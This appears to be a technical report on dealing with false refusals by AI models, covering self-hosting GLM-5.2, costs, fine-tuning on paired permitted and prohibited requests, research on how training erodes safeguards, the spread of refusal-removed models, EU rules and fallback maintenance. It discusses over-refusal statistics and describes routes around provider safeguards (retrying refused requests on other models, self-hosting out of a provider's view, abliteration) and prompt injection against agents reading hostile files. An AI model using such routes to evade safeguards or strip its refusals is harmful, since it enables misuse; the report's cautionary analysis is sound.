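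Open-weight models also refuse some requests, so the team has to measure how often each candidate does. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It never refused on ten exploit-building tasks without an openly malicious purpose. UK AISI found that another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused security tasks, mainly in reverse engineering. The team can test each candidate on the prompts described earlier, which its assistant should never refuse. If the best candidate refuses too many, fine-tuning may help.

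The main hardware requirement is memory. GLM-5.2, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of its 744 billion parameters for each token but needs all of them in memory. They take up about 1,490 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, 744 at 8 bits, and a little over 372 at 4 bits. A server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the 8-bit version fits and leaves about 380 gigabytes for the conversations in progress. The 16-bit version needs a second server or GPUs with more memory.

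Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, can make the model worse. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 and checked it by reproducing two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores. A team can do the same, and should test the exact files it will use. According to its page, one home-made 4-bit version, *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*, keeps an estimated 92–96% of the quality of Nvidia's version, but nobody has run benchmarks on it. Settings also affect performance. CAISI's maths scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

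Next, the team has to decide who may use the model. GLM-5.2 will help build exploits, and on the company's own server no provider is watching for misuse. The company can restrict access to named staff, log their requests and review the logs. It should also limit what the model can reach, because an attacker's files may contain text written to take control of an AI agent that reads them. GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly known attacks of this kind that CAISI tried, but CAISI's automated search for new ones succeeded sooner against it than against closed US models. An agent that reads hostile files therefore shouldn't have working credentials or unrestricted internet access.

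The last step is to rehearse the switch. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attacker files. The team would start the model from nothing, give it an old incident and time how long it takes to produce a correct first finding. The team should also keep its own copy of the model files, because downloading 744 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about an hour and forty minutes even at full speed, and Hugging Face, where many teams would get the files, was itself attacked in July.

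### Hosted and self-hosted models compared

A developer can also use an open-weight model that another company hosts, as techtipsy did. The developer then doesn't need the hardware to run the model, but relies on an outside provider again.

| | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model hosted by others | Open-weight model on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Highest, where the safeguards allow the work | Some months behind | The same, if the team sets it up correctly |
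| Cost | Per token | Per token, usually lower | Mostly fixed |
| Data | Goes to the provider, which may keep it | Goes to the host | Stays with the company |
| Filters outside the model | The provider's | The host's, if any | Only those the company adds |
| Keeping it running and secure | Provider | Host | Company |
| Watching for misuse | Provider and company | Host and company | Company |

Data control may be the strongest reason to self-host. thezvi reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers had to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 at its launch. A company may not want anyone else to store a log full of working passwords. If the company rents its server from a cloud provider, as CAISI did, the data leaves its building, but no model provider receives it.

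Many teams stay with hosted models because of the duties in the last two rows. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says that building and running top-tier models in-house "isn't realistic for most security teams" because it requires too much computing power and expertise. Talos advises these teams to monitor refusal rates and plan from the results. Hugging Face, by contrast, already had the staff and infrastructure to run large models.

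### What self-hosting costs

This cost comparison assumes a tool that sends 10,000 requests a day, or 300,000 in a 30-day month, each with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At the prices used for the fallback example, a request costs 3.6 cents with Fable 5.2 and 2.25 cents with Opus 4.8.

In UK AISI's tests, a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's prices. If the same ratio applies to Opus 4.8 and to short requests, hosted GLM-5.2 costs about 1.2 cents per request.

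The break-even estimate for self-hosting assumes that a server with eight H200 GPUs rents for $25 an hour, or $18,000 a month, and that staff time for maintaining it costs another $4,000 a month. A team can replace both figures with its own quotes. Self-hosting breaks even when monthly requests equal the fixed monthly cost divided by the hosted price per request. Against Opus 4.8, that is $22,000 / $0.0225, or about 978,000 requests a month.

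| Option | Cost of 300,000 requests a month | Requests a day at which one's own server costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $10,800 | 20,400 |
| Opus 4.8 | $6,750 | 32,600 |
| GLM-5.2, hosted by others | About $3,700 | About 60,000 |
| GLM-5.2 on a rented server | $22,000 | – |

At 10,000 requests a day, self-hosting costs twice as much as the most expensive hosted option and six times as much as the same model from a hosting provider. If the server rents for $40 an hour instead, self-hosting breaks even with Opus 4.8 at about 48,600 requests a day rather than 32,600.

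These break-even points assume that one server can handle the load. At 60,000 requests a day, it would have to write about 350 tokens per second on average, or over 1,000 if all the requests arrive in an eight-hour working day. The rate would be higher if the model reasons before each answer. A load test would show whether the team needs a second server, which would nearly double the fixed cost.

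Self-hosting costs much more per request if the model handles only refused requests. If hosted models refuse 2% of the 10,000 daily requests, the company's own server handles 6,000 requests a month at $3.67 each, compared with about 1.2 cents each from a company that hosts GLM-5.2. Keeping a permanent server just for false refusals therefore makes sense only if the data can't go to an outside host or the refused work is very valuable.

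For emergencies, a team can rent the server only when needed. Renting it for five days at $25 an hour costs $3,000, and four eight-hour rehearsals a year add $800. A suitable server might not be available on the day of an attack, so the team may have to pay extra to reserve one.

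## Fine-tuning an open-weight model to refuse less

An open-weight model may still refuse legitimate work when a team runs it on its own server. The team can then fine-tune it, but people use "fine-tuning" to mean three different things, with very different effects on safety.

| Job | What the team changes | What should happen to prohibited requests |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a domain | Knowledge, style or format, using examples of the work | Nothing, though refusals may become rarer by accident |
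| Correcting false refusals | Replies to permitted requests that the model wrongly declines | The model still refuses them |
| Refusal removal | The tendency to refuse anything | The model answers them |

Suppose a model fails to explain a script that incident responders found on a hacked server. If it refuses but explains other scripts well, it has the knowledge, and the team needs to correct a false refusal. If it tries but gets the script wrong, it needs domain training. Removing the model's refusals altogether would also get the script explained, but the model would then write new attack scripts for anyone with access to it.

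### Building the training set

To correct false refusals, reviewers take refused requests from the product's logs and use the written policy to decide which ones the model should have answered. For each of these, someone writes a similar request that the policy prohibits. One pair might be "Explain how this phishing email wins the reader's trust" and "Write a phishing email that wins this customer's trust". Because the words overlap, the model has to learn to tell the requests apart by what they ask for.

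The training set pairs permitted requests with full answers and prohibited requests with refusals. The answers need to be full because a model trained on hedged half-answers will probably produce more of them. The set also needs ordinary requests with good answers so that the model keeps its general ability.

The harmless requests used for training should resemble the ones the model wrongly refuses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models more often reject harmless requests whose meaning is close to phrases they have learned to refuse. Training on harmless requests matched to those phrases substantially reduced false refusals, and the models still resisted jailbreaks. But the paper identified refusals by keyword, which can miscount them badly.

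Before training, the team sets some pairs aside for testing. Both halves of a pair, and any close variants, have to go in the same set. If one version of the phishing question is in the training set and another is in the test set, a good score may only mean that the model memorized the question.

The team can then update all of the model's parameters or use a *low-rank update*, usually called LoRA. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers (matrices). LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and learns a correction made from two much smaller ones:

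W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full update changes about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the software trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. This saves a lot of memory during training, although the software still has to load the whole original model. Most teams can't do a full update on a model as large as GLM-5.2.

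During training, the software adjusts these numbers to make each target reply more probable. It usually goes through the set several times. The team can save a copy of the model after each pass and test every copy, because the last one isn't always the best.

### Why training only on answers weakens all refusals

A team may be tempted to leave out the prohibited requests, since it only wants more answers. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain why this is risky. Training a model to give reply *y* to request *x* also changes how likely it is to give that reply to another request, *x′*. The change is roughly proportional to the similarity of the two requests:

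ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here *K* measures how much a parameter change that affects the model's response to one request also affects its response to the other. Lu and colleagues compared 25 harmful requests with 25 harmless ones that looked harmful, and found that *K* between the two groups was high and stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. When they taught models to refuse harmful requests, the models also refused more of the harmless ones.

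The formula also works in the other direction, so a model that learns to answer the lookalikes should become more likely to answer the harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that supports this. He and colleagues selected harmless examples that resembled harmful data in the model's internal representations, and training on them weakened the model's safeguards. The permitted half of a set of pairs contains similar examples, so the refusals in the other half have to counteract their effect.

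Lu and colleagues cite research suggesting that the first token of a reply largely determines whether a model refuses. If every reply in the training set starts with an answer, the model probably becomes less likely to start with a refusal, whatever the request.

### A run that looks successful and isn't

In this invented example, a team tests a model on 500 benign and 500 harmful requests held out of training. It then tries two training sets, one with only answered requests and one with pairs.

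| | Benign requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 150 (30%) | 475 (95%) | 80.6 |
| After training on answers only | 20 (4%) | 300 (60%) | 73.8 |
| After training on pairs | 40 (8%) | 470 (94%) | 93.0 |

Training only on answers removes 130 of the 150 false refusals, while training on the pairs removes 110. But the model now answers 200 harmful requests instead of 25, and the combined score, the same harmonic mean that Yang and colleagues used for audio models, falls below its starting value.

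The result for the pairs is also less certain than it looks, because a refusal rate of 94% measured on 500 harmful requests has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to one point would take around 2,200 harmful requests. These requests should include the prohibited halves of held-out pairs, because a model can keep refusing blatant requests while starting to answer subtler ones.

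The result of one training run may also be luck. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) addresses this by repeating its test five times, each time with a new sample of 2,000 school maths problems. In each run, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on the problems and tested it on 420 harmful and 350 benign requests. A judge model from another company labelled the replies, because phrase matching undercounts refusals by fine-tuned models.

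### Separating similar requests before safety training

Adding harmless prompts that look like harmful ones to the training data, paired with answers, doesn't always work. Lu and colleagues first gave three small models ordinary safety training on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. In a second version, they added harmless lookalikes from XSTest to this data. Their method, contrastive refinement, instead uses the lookalikes in a separate stage before safety training.

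In that stage, the software compares the model's internal representations of 250 lookalikes and 500 harmful requests. It adjusts the model to bring the representations within each group closer together and move the two groups apart, most strongly for the pairs that are hardest to separate. The model learns to refuse only after this stage. If the stage works, *K* between the groups is lower, and the refusals spread less to the lookalikes.

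The table shows what percentage of 1,319 benign OR-Bench requests each model answered, and what percentage of its replies to 938 harmful requests a judge model considered safe.

| Model | Benign answered: ordinary training | Lookalikes added | Contrastive refinement | Safe replies: ordinary training | Contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 | 69 | 83 | 72 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 53 | 71 | 95 | 94 |
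| Llama-3-8B | 59 | 59 | 85 | 93 | 91 |

Adding the lookalikes helped only one of the three models on this test, perhaps because they were such a small part of the data. Contrastive refinement helped all three and reduced safety only slightly in the two larger models. But Llama-3-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred its replies to those of the ordinarily trained model only 46% of the time. The method also did very well on XSTest, but OR-Bench is the fairer test because the method's 250 lookalikes came from XSTest.

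These experiments started with base models, which had not yet had safety training. Most developers download a model that already refuses, and the paper doesn't show how well contrastive refinement would reduce false refusals in such a model.

### What a refusal example should contain

The wording of the refusals in the training set matters too. A typical refusal opens with a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gives a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two parts. They trained base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, and changed only the form of the replies to the harmful requests.

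The next table gives the percentage of requests each model answered. The harmful requests come from two collections, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, in that order.

| Reply to harmful requests in training | Llama-3.1-8B: XSTest benign | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | Mistral-7B: XSTest benign | Mistral-7B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39 | 2 and 2 | 49 | 1 and 0 |
| Stock refusal only | 48 | 3 and 2 | 56 | 5 and 1 |
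| Reason only | 71 | 2 and 6 | 75 | 4 and 6 |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80 | 4 and 5 | 83 | 6 and 8 |

Without the stock phrase, the models answered far more benign requests. Naming the act helped further, for example by saying that counterfeiting money is illegal rather than that "this kind of behavior" is. The loss of safety, which Kim and Kim describe as rare, isn't negligible for Mistral. The version that named the act answered 6% and 8% of the harmful requests, up from 1% and 0%. On four tests of jailbreak-style requests, models trained on reasons alone were about as safe as those trained on the usual format.

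Repeating the same opening seems to be part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the share of benign XSTest requests that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase is not a refusal. With 15 different refusal phrases instead of one, the share was 55%. The model apparently learns to produce the same opening whenever it sees words that often appear in harmful requests.

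They tested this link by adding a stock refusal only to training examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but this is weaker evidence because it also fell to 42% when the refusals were attached to any of the other four words.

A team can write varied refusals for the prohibited half of its pairs, each explaining what is wrong with the specific request. It will then need a judge model to count the refusals, because a phrase matcher would miss most of them.

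### False refusals differ from task to task

Maskey and colleagues looked for activation patterns in Llama-3.1-8B that accompany refusal. They compared justified refusals with refusals of harmless tasks on alarming text, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" as positive or negative. The pattern for justified refusals was much the same across tasks, while the pattern for false refusals differed for each task and stayed close to the pattern for normal answers to that task.

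This suggests that a team should collect pairs from every task in which it sees false refusals, because examples from translation may do little to reduce false refusals in sentiment analysis.

It also explains why suppressing the shared refusal pattern is a poor way to fix false refusals. When Maskey and colleagues suppressed it, false refusals fell from 55% to 25%, but justified refusals fell further, from 65% to 20%. A version adapted to each task removed all the false refusals in the test but also reduced justified ones to 30%. The experiment used only a few dozen false refusals, so the exact rates could easily change in a larger test.

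Some methods reduce false refusals without training or otherwise altering the model. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, found that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin an answer are still among its likely next words. Their method compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without an extremely strict safety instruction, and uses the difference to correct the choice of next word. Across five sets of requests, it reduced refusals of harmless requests by a modest 10.35% on average and slightly increased refusals of malicious ones.

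### How harmless training data can weaken safeguards

Domain training can unintentionally reduce refusals. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples from standard datasets could compromise a model's safeguards, and several later studies found the same. One proposed explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so further training can easily undo it.

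More recent results are mixed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models with LoRA and gave them 1,840 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard, a judge model, labelled harmful, for the version of each model that was most accurate at its new task.

| Model | Before | After maths | After science | After yes/no questions | After multiple choice |
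|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

Excluding the multiple-choice column, the share of harmful replies rose in seven of the twelve cases, and in six of those seven it rose by less than three percentage points. For Qwen3-4B, it fell sharply each time. Harmless training data can therefore weaken safeguards, but it doesn't always.

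The two very high figures under multiple choice are mostly due to measurement error. Qwen models trained to answer with a single letter also replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A team that trains a model to produce short labels should read some of the replies before trusting a safety score.

The choice of test can change whether a fine-tuned model appears safer or less safe than the original. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked clearly safer on one collection of harmful requests and less safe on another. Because no single collection is conclusive, Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined four.

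Harmful examples in the training data do much more damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B's refusal rate fell below 30% on all three adversarial tests after exposure to only ten. Such examples could come from a company's own logs, if an earlier model answered requests it should have refused. Ten would be just 0.2% of 5,000 logged answers. They may do less harm when mixed with thousands of good examples, but removing them before training takes little effort.

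Some training methods are designed to protect the safeguards. One of them, SafeLoRA, compares a safety-trained model with its base version to find the changes associated with safety, then adjusts the fine-tuning update to fit them. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B after maths training, harmful replies fell from 6.9% to 3.2% and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. After science training, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 69.9% with the most accurate SafeLoRA version, and harmful replies rose from 3.6% to 6.7%. A team that tries SafeLoRA still has to run the same tests afterwards.

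All of these models are tiny next to GLM-5.2, so the size of the effect in a large model may be quite different.

### Refusal removal

Removing refusals changes the model's parameters, so the change persists in every conversation and every copy of the modified model. It doesn't affect filters outside the model. People usually do it by suppressing the internal pattern associated with refusal or by training the model further, and some merge the result with other models.

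Models modified to refuse less comply with most harmful requests, but a company that adopts one can still meet refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites a study by Sokhansanj in which modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The abstract of that study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, adds that the success of the modification didn't depend on model size, since some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as versions with 70 billion.

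The effect on ability is less clear. The closest evidence comes from two methods that Lu and colleagues compared with their own. Both adjust a model's internal refusal patterns while it runs, to reduce false refusals rather than remove all refusals. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. But a judge preferred the adjusted models' replies to the ordinarily trained model's only 36% to 47% of the time. Removing refusals may also make replies worse in ways that multiple-choice tests miss, so a team shouldn't rely on those tests alone.

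These models are easy to find. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when a tool automated most of the work, and about 338 a month appeared after that. By May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

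Other counts differ because researchers search for different labels and treat copies differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 such models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The average is a poor guide to a typical model because the most popular models raise it. Even the tenth most popular had over 2.5 million downloads, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, and what people do with the models is hard to observe because they run them on their own computers.

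10a Labs found 1,643 public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended these models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of the projects, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. These shares are rough because a single AI model classified the projects and no person checked its accuracy.

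Companies also sell access to such models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a service offering a modified GLM-5.3 for offensive security work and testing AI agents. Customers can add their own restrictions, but the service had no robust identity check when it launched. Some security firms find these models valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones.

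Hugging Face may remove a model that a company depends on. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November that the site had taken down a model marketed for cyberattacks, although many others remained. Removing the original does little to limit a model's spread, because copies often survive in other accounts.

For most companies, removing a model's refusals is the wrong way to fix false refusals. It also removes justified refusals, which the company then has to replace with its own filters.

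### Licences and EU rules for modified models

A company needs permission to alter a model and, if it plans to share the result, to distribute it. GLM-5.2's MIT licence allows both. Other licences add conditions that still apply after fine-tuning. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires anyone who distributes a model built on it to begin the new model's name with "Llama" and to follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with unrestricted licences make up a falling share of Hugging Face downloads, mainly because models with acceptable-use policies are replacing them.

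Models that other people have modified are riskier because their pages may not mention a licence. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which only 32% specified one. Without a licence, a company has no clear permission to use the model in a product. The original model's licence also matters, since someone who modifies a model can't grant rights that the original developer withheld.

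Many teams have a hosted model write the training answers, but some providers' terms forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models.

In the EU, a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider of that model under the AI Act. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A provider has to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. For a modifier, these duties normally cover only its changes.

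Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. If the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train the whole model on another 5 trillion to reach the threshold. Three passes over 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each would use 30 million tokens, about 1/170,000 of that amount.

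If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Running the same 30 million tokens through all 744 billion of GLM-5.2's parameters would therefore take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/250 of the lower threshold.

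The Commission's test measures the computing power used to change a model, regardless of what the change does. Removing refusals takes very little computing power, so someone who strips a model of its safeguards would normally stay below the threshold, as would a company that teaches the model a log format.

The Act has a separate rule for systems that companies build with models. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little it trained the model. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation and arrange for human oversight.

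## Keeping the added code and models working

A workaround for false refusals depends on things the developer doesn't control, such as model names, request settings, prices and how a provider's classifier behaves. All of these changed in 2026, so refusal-handling code could stop working without anyone editing it.

### One workaround from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model's weapons filters sometimes blocked harmless requests, so Anthropic advised developers to retry blocked requests automatically with the older Sonnet 4 and log each incident. Anthropic's developer documentation gave the model name to use in the code, `claude-sonnet-4-20250514`. The table shows the timeline for a program built on this advice, with dates from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and *Model deprecations*.

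| Date | What Anthropic did | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Recommended Sonnet 4 for requests that Sonnet 4.5 blocks | The retry works |
| 14 April 2026 | Announced Sonnet 4's retirement | The developer has 62 days to replace it |
| 9 June | Released Fable 5 with built-in fallback to Opus 4.8 | None, unless the developer rewrites the retry |
| 15 June | Retired Sonnet 4 | Every retry fails |
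| 24 July | Added default routing, which needs a new request header | None, but June's fallback code is already out of date |
| 30 November | Retired Sonnet 4.5 | Every request fails |

Between 15 June and 30 November, the program still detected refusals from Sonnet 4.5, but its retries got a 404 error because Sonnet 4 was no longer available. Depending on how it handled errors, the program might crash or keep repeating a call that could not succeed. If it ignored the error and showed the original refusal, the team might not notice for months. Only refused requests went to Sonnet 4, so a test that didn't trigger a refusal would have passed.

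Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It emails customers with active deployments and offers an export that shows usage by model. A fallback model that hasn't run recently may not trigger an email or appear in the export, so a team should also search its code and settings for model names.

Retirement dates also depend on the platform. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud set their own. According to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, the data company Snowflake planned to drop Sonnet 4 from several products on 19 May, almost four weeks before Anthropic retired it. Snowflake also planned to drop two of OpenAI's open-weight models on 1 May, so switching to an open-weight model doesn't avoid retirements if another company hosts it.

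Replacing Sonnet 4 with the model Anthropic recommends may not restore the workaround. Anthropic recommended Sonnet 4.6 in June and Sonnet 5.5 by December, but both recommendations were for general use, and the program used Sonnet 4 because its safeguards were different. Sonnet 5.5 has its own safety classifiers, which may stop the same requests. A later version of Anthropic's advice on refusals names Haiku 4.5 instead. The safest way to choose a replacement is to send each candidate the saved requests that were wrongly refused and see which ones it answers.

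Developers who adopted the built-in fallback in June also had to keep up with changes. At first, Anthropic rejected any fallback request whose header wasn't dated 2026-06-01, but default routing needs a header dated 2026-07-01. If every model refused, the client library returned the original refusal in June, but by November it returned the last one. A program that logs the refusal category might therefore record a different reason for the same event.

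The list of categories grew from two in May to five in November. Anthropic documented cyber and biological harm on 28 May, then added reasoning extraction on 9 June, the development of competing AI models by 16 June and general harms by 24 November. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 at first silently downgraded some requests about AI development, and that Anthropic agreed to make this visible the day after launch. The category for competing AI models probably came from that change. A program with a separate rule for each category needs a default rule for category names it doesn't recognise.

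### What the billing change breaks

On 2 June Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that arrive before any output, and on 24 September it resumed charging for three categories of them. It also changed its rules for rate limits.

| | 16 June 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber refusal before any output | Free | Free |
| Refusal before any output for biology, competing AI models or reasoning extraction | Free | Charged like any other request |
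| Refusal partway through an answer | Input and text so far | The same |
| Refusals before any output count towards the rate limit | No | Yes |

The charge matters most for long inputs. For example, a company might use Fable 5.1 to read biology papers, sending 10,000 requests a day with 20,000 input tokens each. The classifier stops 5% of them before any output, and the company resends those 500 to Opus 5. If nothing is cached, each refusal costs 20 cents at Fable 5.1's input price of $10 per million tokens, or $100 a day in total. Input for the retries costs another $50 a day. A budget based on the June rules would include the retries but not the refusals, so it would be too low by $36,500 a year, or about 5% of the company's input bill.

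Software that tracks spending has to check the category of each refusal. Cyber refusals are free, but the API still reports token counts for them, so multiplying tokens by price would overstate their cost. Counting every refusal as free would miss the charges for biology refusals. The team should keep the list of charged categories in a settings file, because Anthropic says the list may change.

The change in rate limits can break a retry loop. Under the June rules, a program that kept resending a refused request to the same model wasted time but no money or capacity. Suppose the limit is 1,000 requests a minute and 900 arrive, of which the classifier stops 27. The program tries each of those 27 five times in total within the minute, and every attempt fails. In June, only the 873 answered requests would have counted toward the limit. In November, the 900 requests and 108 repeats make 1,008,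 so the API starts rejecting requests, including harmless ones from other users. Retrying those adds more traffic.

Anthropic's September announcement of the charges doesn't mention rate limits, so a developer who read only the announcement could have fixed the budget and left the loop unchanged. The remedy is to retry once on another model, which has its own rate limit.

### Other changes that cause failures

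Providers can change a hosted model's safeguards without changing its name. Fable 5 got a stricter cyber classifier in July, and Anthropic announced a more lenient one for biology in August. A refusal rate measured on Fable 5 in June was therefore out of date by autumn.

A model can also become unavailable without the usual notice, as Fable 5 did when export controls led Anthropic to suspend it. Anthropic announced its return a day ahead, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. The built-in fallback covers only classifier stops, so developers needed code that resends requests after other errors.

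Refusal detectors become less accurate when the wording of refusals changes. For instance, a phrase list built for GPT-5 mini misses many of Opus 5's refusals. The text Anthropic returns to explain a classifier stop can also change, so Anthropic tells developers to display it but not to write code that searches it for particular words.

Judge models can stop working after an upgrade too. Many developers set `temperature`, which controls how much a model's wording varies, to zero to make labels more consistent. The API version Anthropic released on 21 October rejects this setting for every model. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also reject requests that force the model to use a tool, which is a common way to get a label in a fixed format. Rejected requests produce no labels, which can make the refusal rate appear to fall to zero.

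Prompts adapted to one model may have the opposite effect on another. In Jordan's experiment, sending an exaggerated request first made Opus 5 much more likely to give an opinion and Gemini 3.1 Pro much less likely. After changing models, developers should therefore retest their prompts with and without any sentence added to prevent refusals.

Long conversations add another problem, because models store their reasoning in *thinking blocks* that other models often can't read. Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Opus 5.5, but not the reverse. Blocks from Sonnet 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. If a gateway spreads a conversation over two unlinked accounts to get more capacity, the API drops the blocks but the request still succeeds, so the only symptom may be worse answers.

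A wrapper that edits old messages can cause an error. Suppose it removes encoded data that triggered a classifier from an early message, then resends the conversation with a later thinking block still in it. Fable 5.2 returns a 400 error because the text before the block has changed. By default, Fable 5.1 does this only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, so a wrapper for that model could pass its tests on a developer's old account and fail on a customer's new one.

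An update can also stop a test from triggering the fallback. Developers could once make LiteLLM's gateway simulate a failure by adding a flag to a request. Since version 1.85.0, the gateway has removed this flag from requests, so they go to the main model as usual. A test that checks only whether an answer arrives will then pass even if the fallback is broken. The test should also check the gateway's log, which records how many fallbacks the gateway tried.

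A fine-tuned model doesn't change unless its owner changes it, and no provider can retire the owner's copy. But a LoRA update corrects one particular set of parameters, so a team that moves from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 can't reuse it. The team should test the unmodified new model first, because it may not need fine-tuning. If it does, the team has to train a new update. It can use the same pairs of permitted and prohibited requests, but the new model may wrongly refuse different things.

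### A maintenance routine

The team should keep a register with one entry for each workaround. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Sends biology requests that Fable 5.1 refuses to Opus 5 |
| Reason | In November 2026, reviewers judged 40 of 50 sampled refusals to be false |
| Owner | One named engineer, with a deputy |
| Depends on | Both model names, the header date and the list of charged categories |
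| Off switch | One setting, which needs no new release |
| Expiry date | 1 June 2027 |

The owner reviews the workaround by its expiry date and either renews or removes it. A sensible expiry date is six months after the last review or the earliest date on which the provider may retire any model the workaround names, whichever comes first. Anthropic publishes these earliest dates. An older version of its deprecations page listed dates for four models that it has since retired, all between 0 and 62 days after the listed date. It retired Opus 4.1 on the listed date, so a review that day would have left no time to spare.

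A daily job can check the register against Anthropic's Models API, which lists the available models and, with the right header, the permitted fallbacks for each one. The job can alert the owner when a name is missing.

The team also needs a fixed test set, for example 300 benign requests and 300 that the provider's policy disallows. The disallowed requests should be mild violations, because OpenAI can suspend access after suspicious cybersecurity traffic. Running all 600 on Fable 5.2 costs about $22 at the prices and request sizes in the fallback example.

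The team should run the set before every change of model, gateway or client library, and also once a month to catch changes that a provider makes without changing the model name. Each run should test the main model and each fallback model separately, as well as the whole system, because a good fallback can hide a large increase in the main model's refusals.

Because both runs use the same prompts, the team can learn more by comparing results prompt by prompt than by comparing two refusal rates. Suppose the old model refuses 12 of the 300 benign requests and the new one refuses 20, with nine refused by both. That leaves three refused only by the old model and 11 refused only by the new one. If the models were equally likely to refuse, these 14 requests should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 3, in either direction, would happen by chance about 6% of the time. This is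 a reason to run more prompts before switching, but it doesn't prove that the new model is worse.

### Finding out whether a workaround is still needed

Logs can show when some workarounds are no longer needed. A fallback runs only after a refusal, so if the provider improves its classifier, the log shows fewer fallbacks. A rule that sends every biology question to an older model leaves no such evidence, because the newer model never receives those questions. Code that removes data from every prompt also leaves none, because the model never receives the full prompt. Workarounds that act before a refusal therefore most need a test that switches them off.

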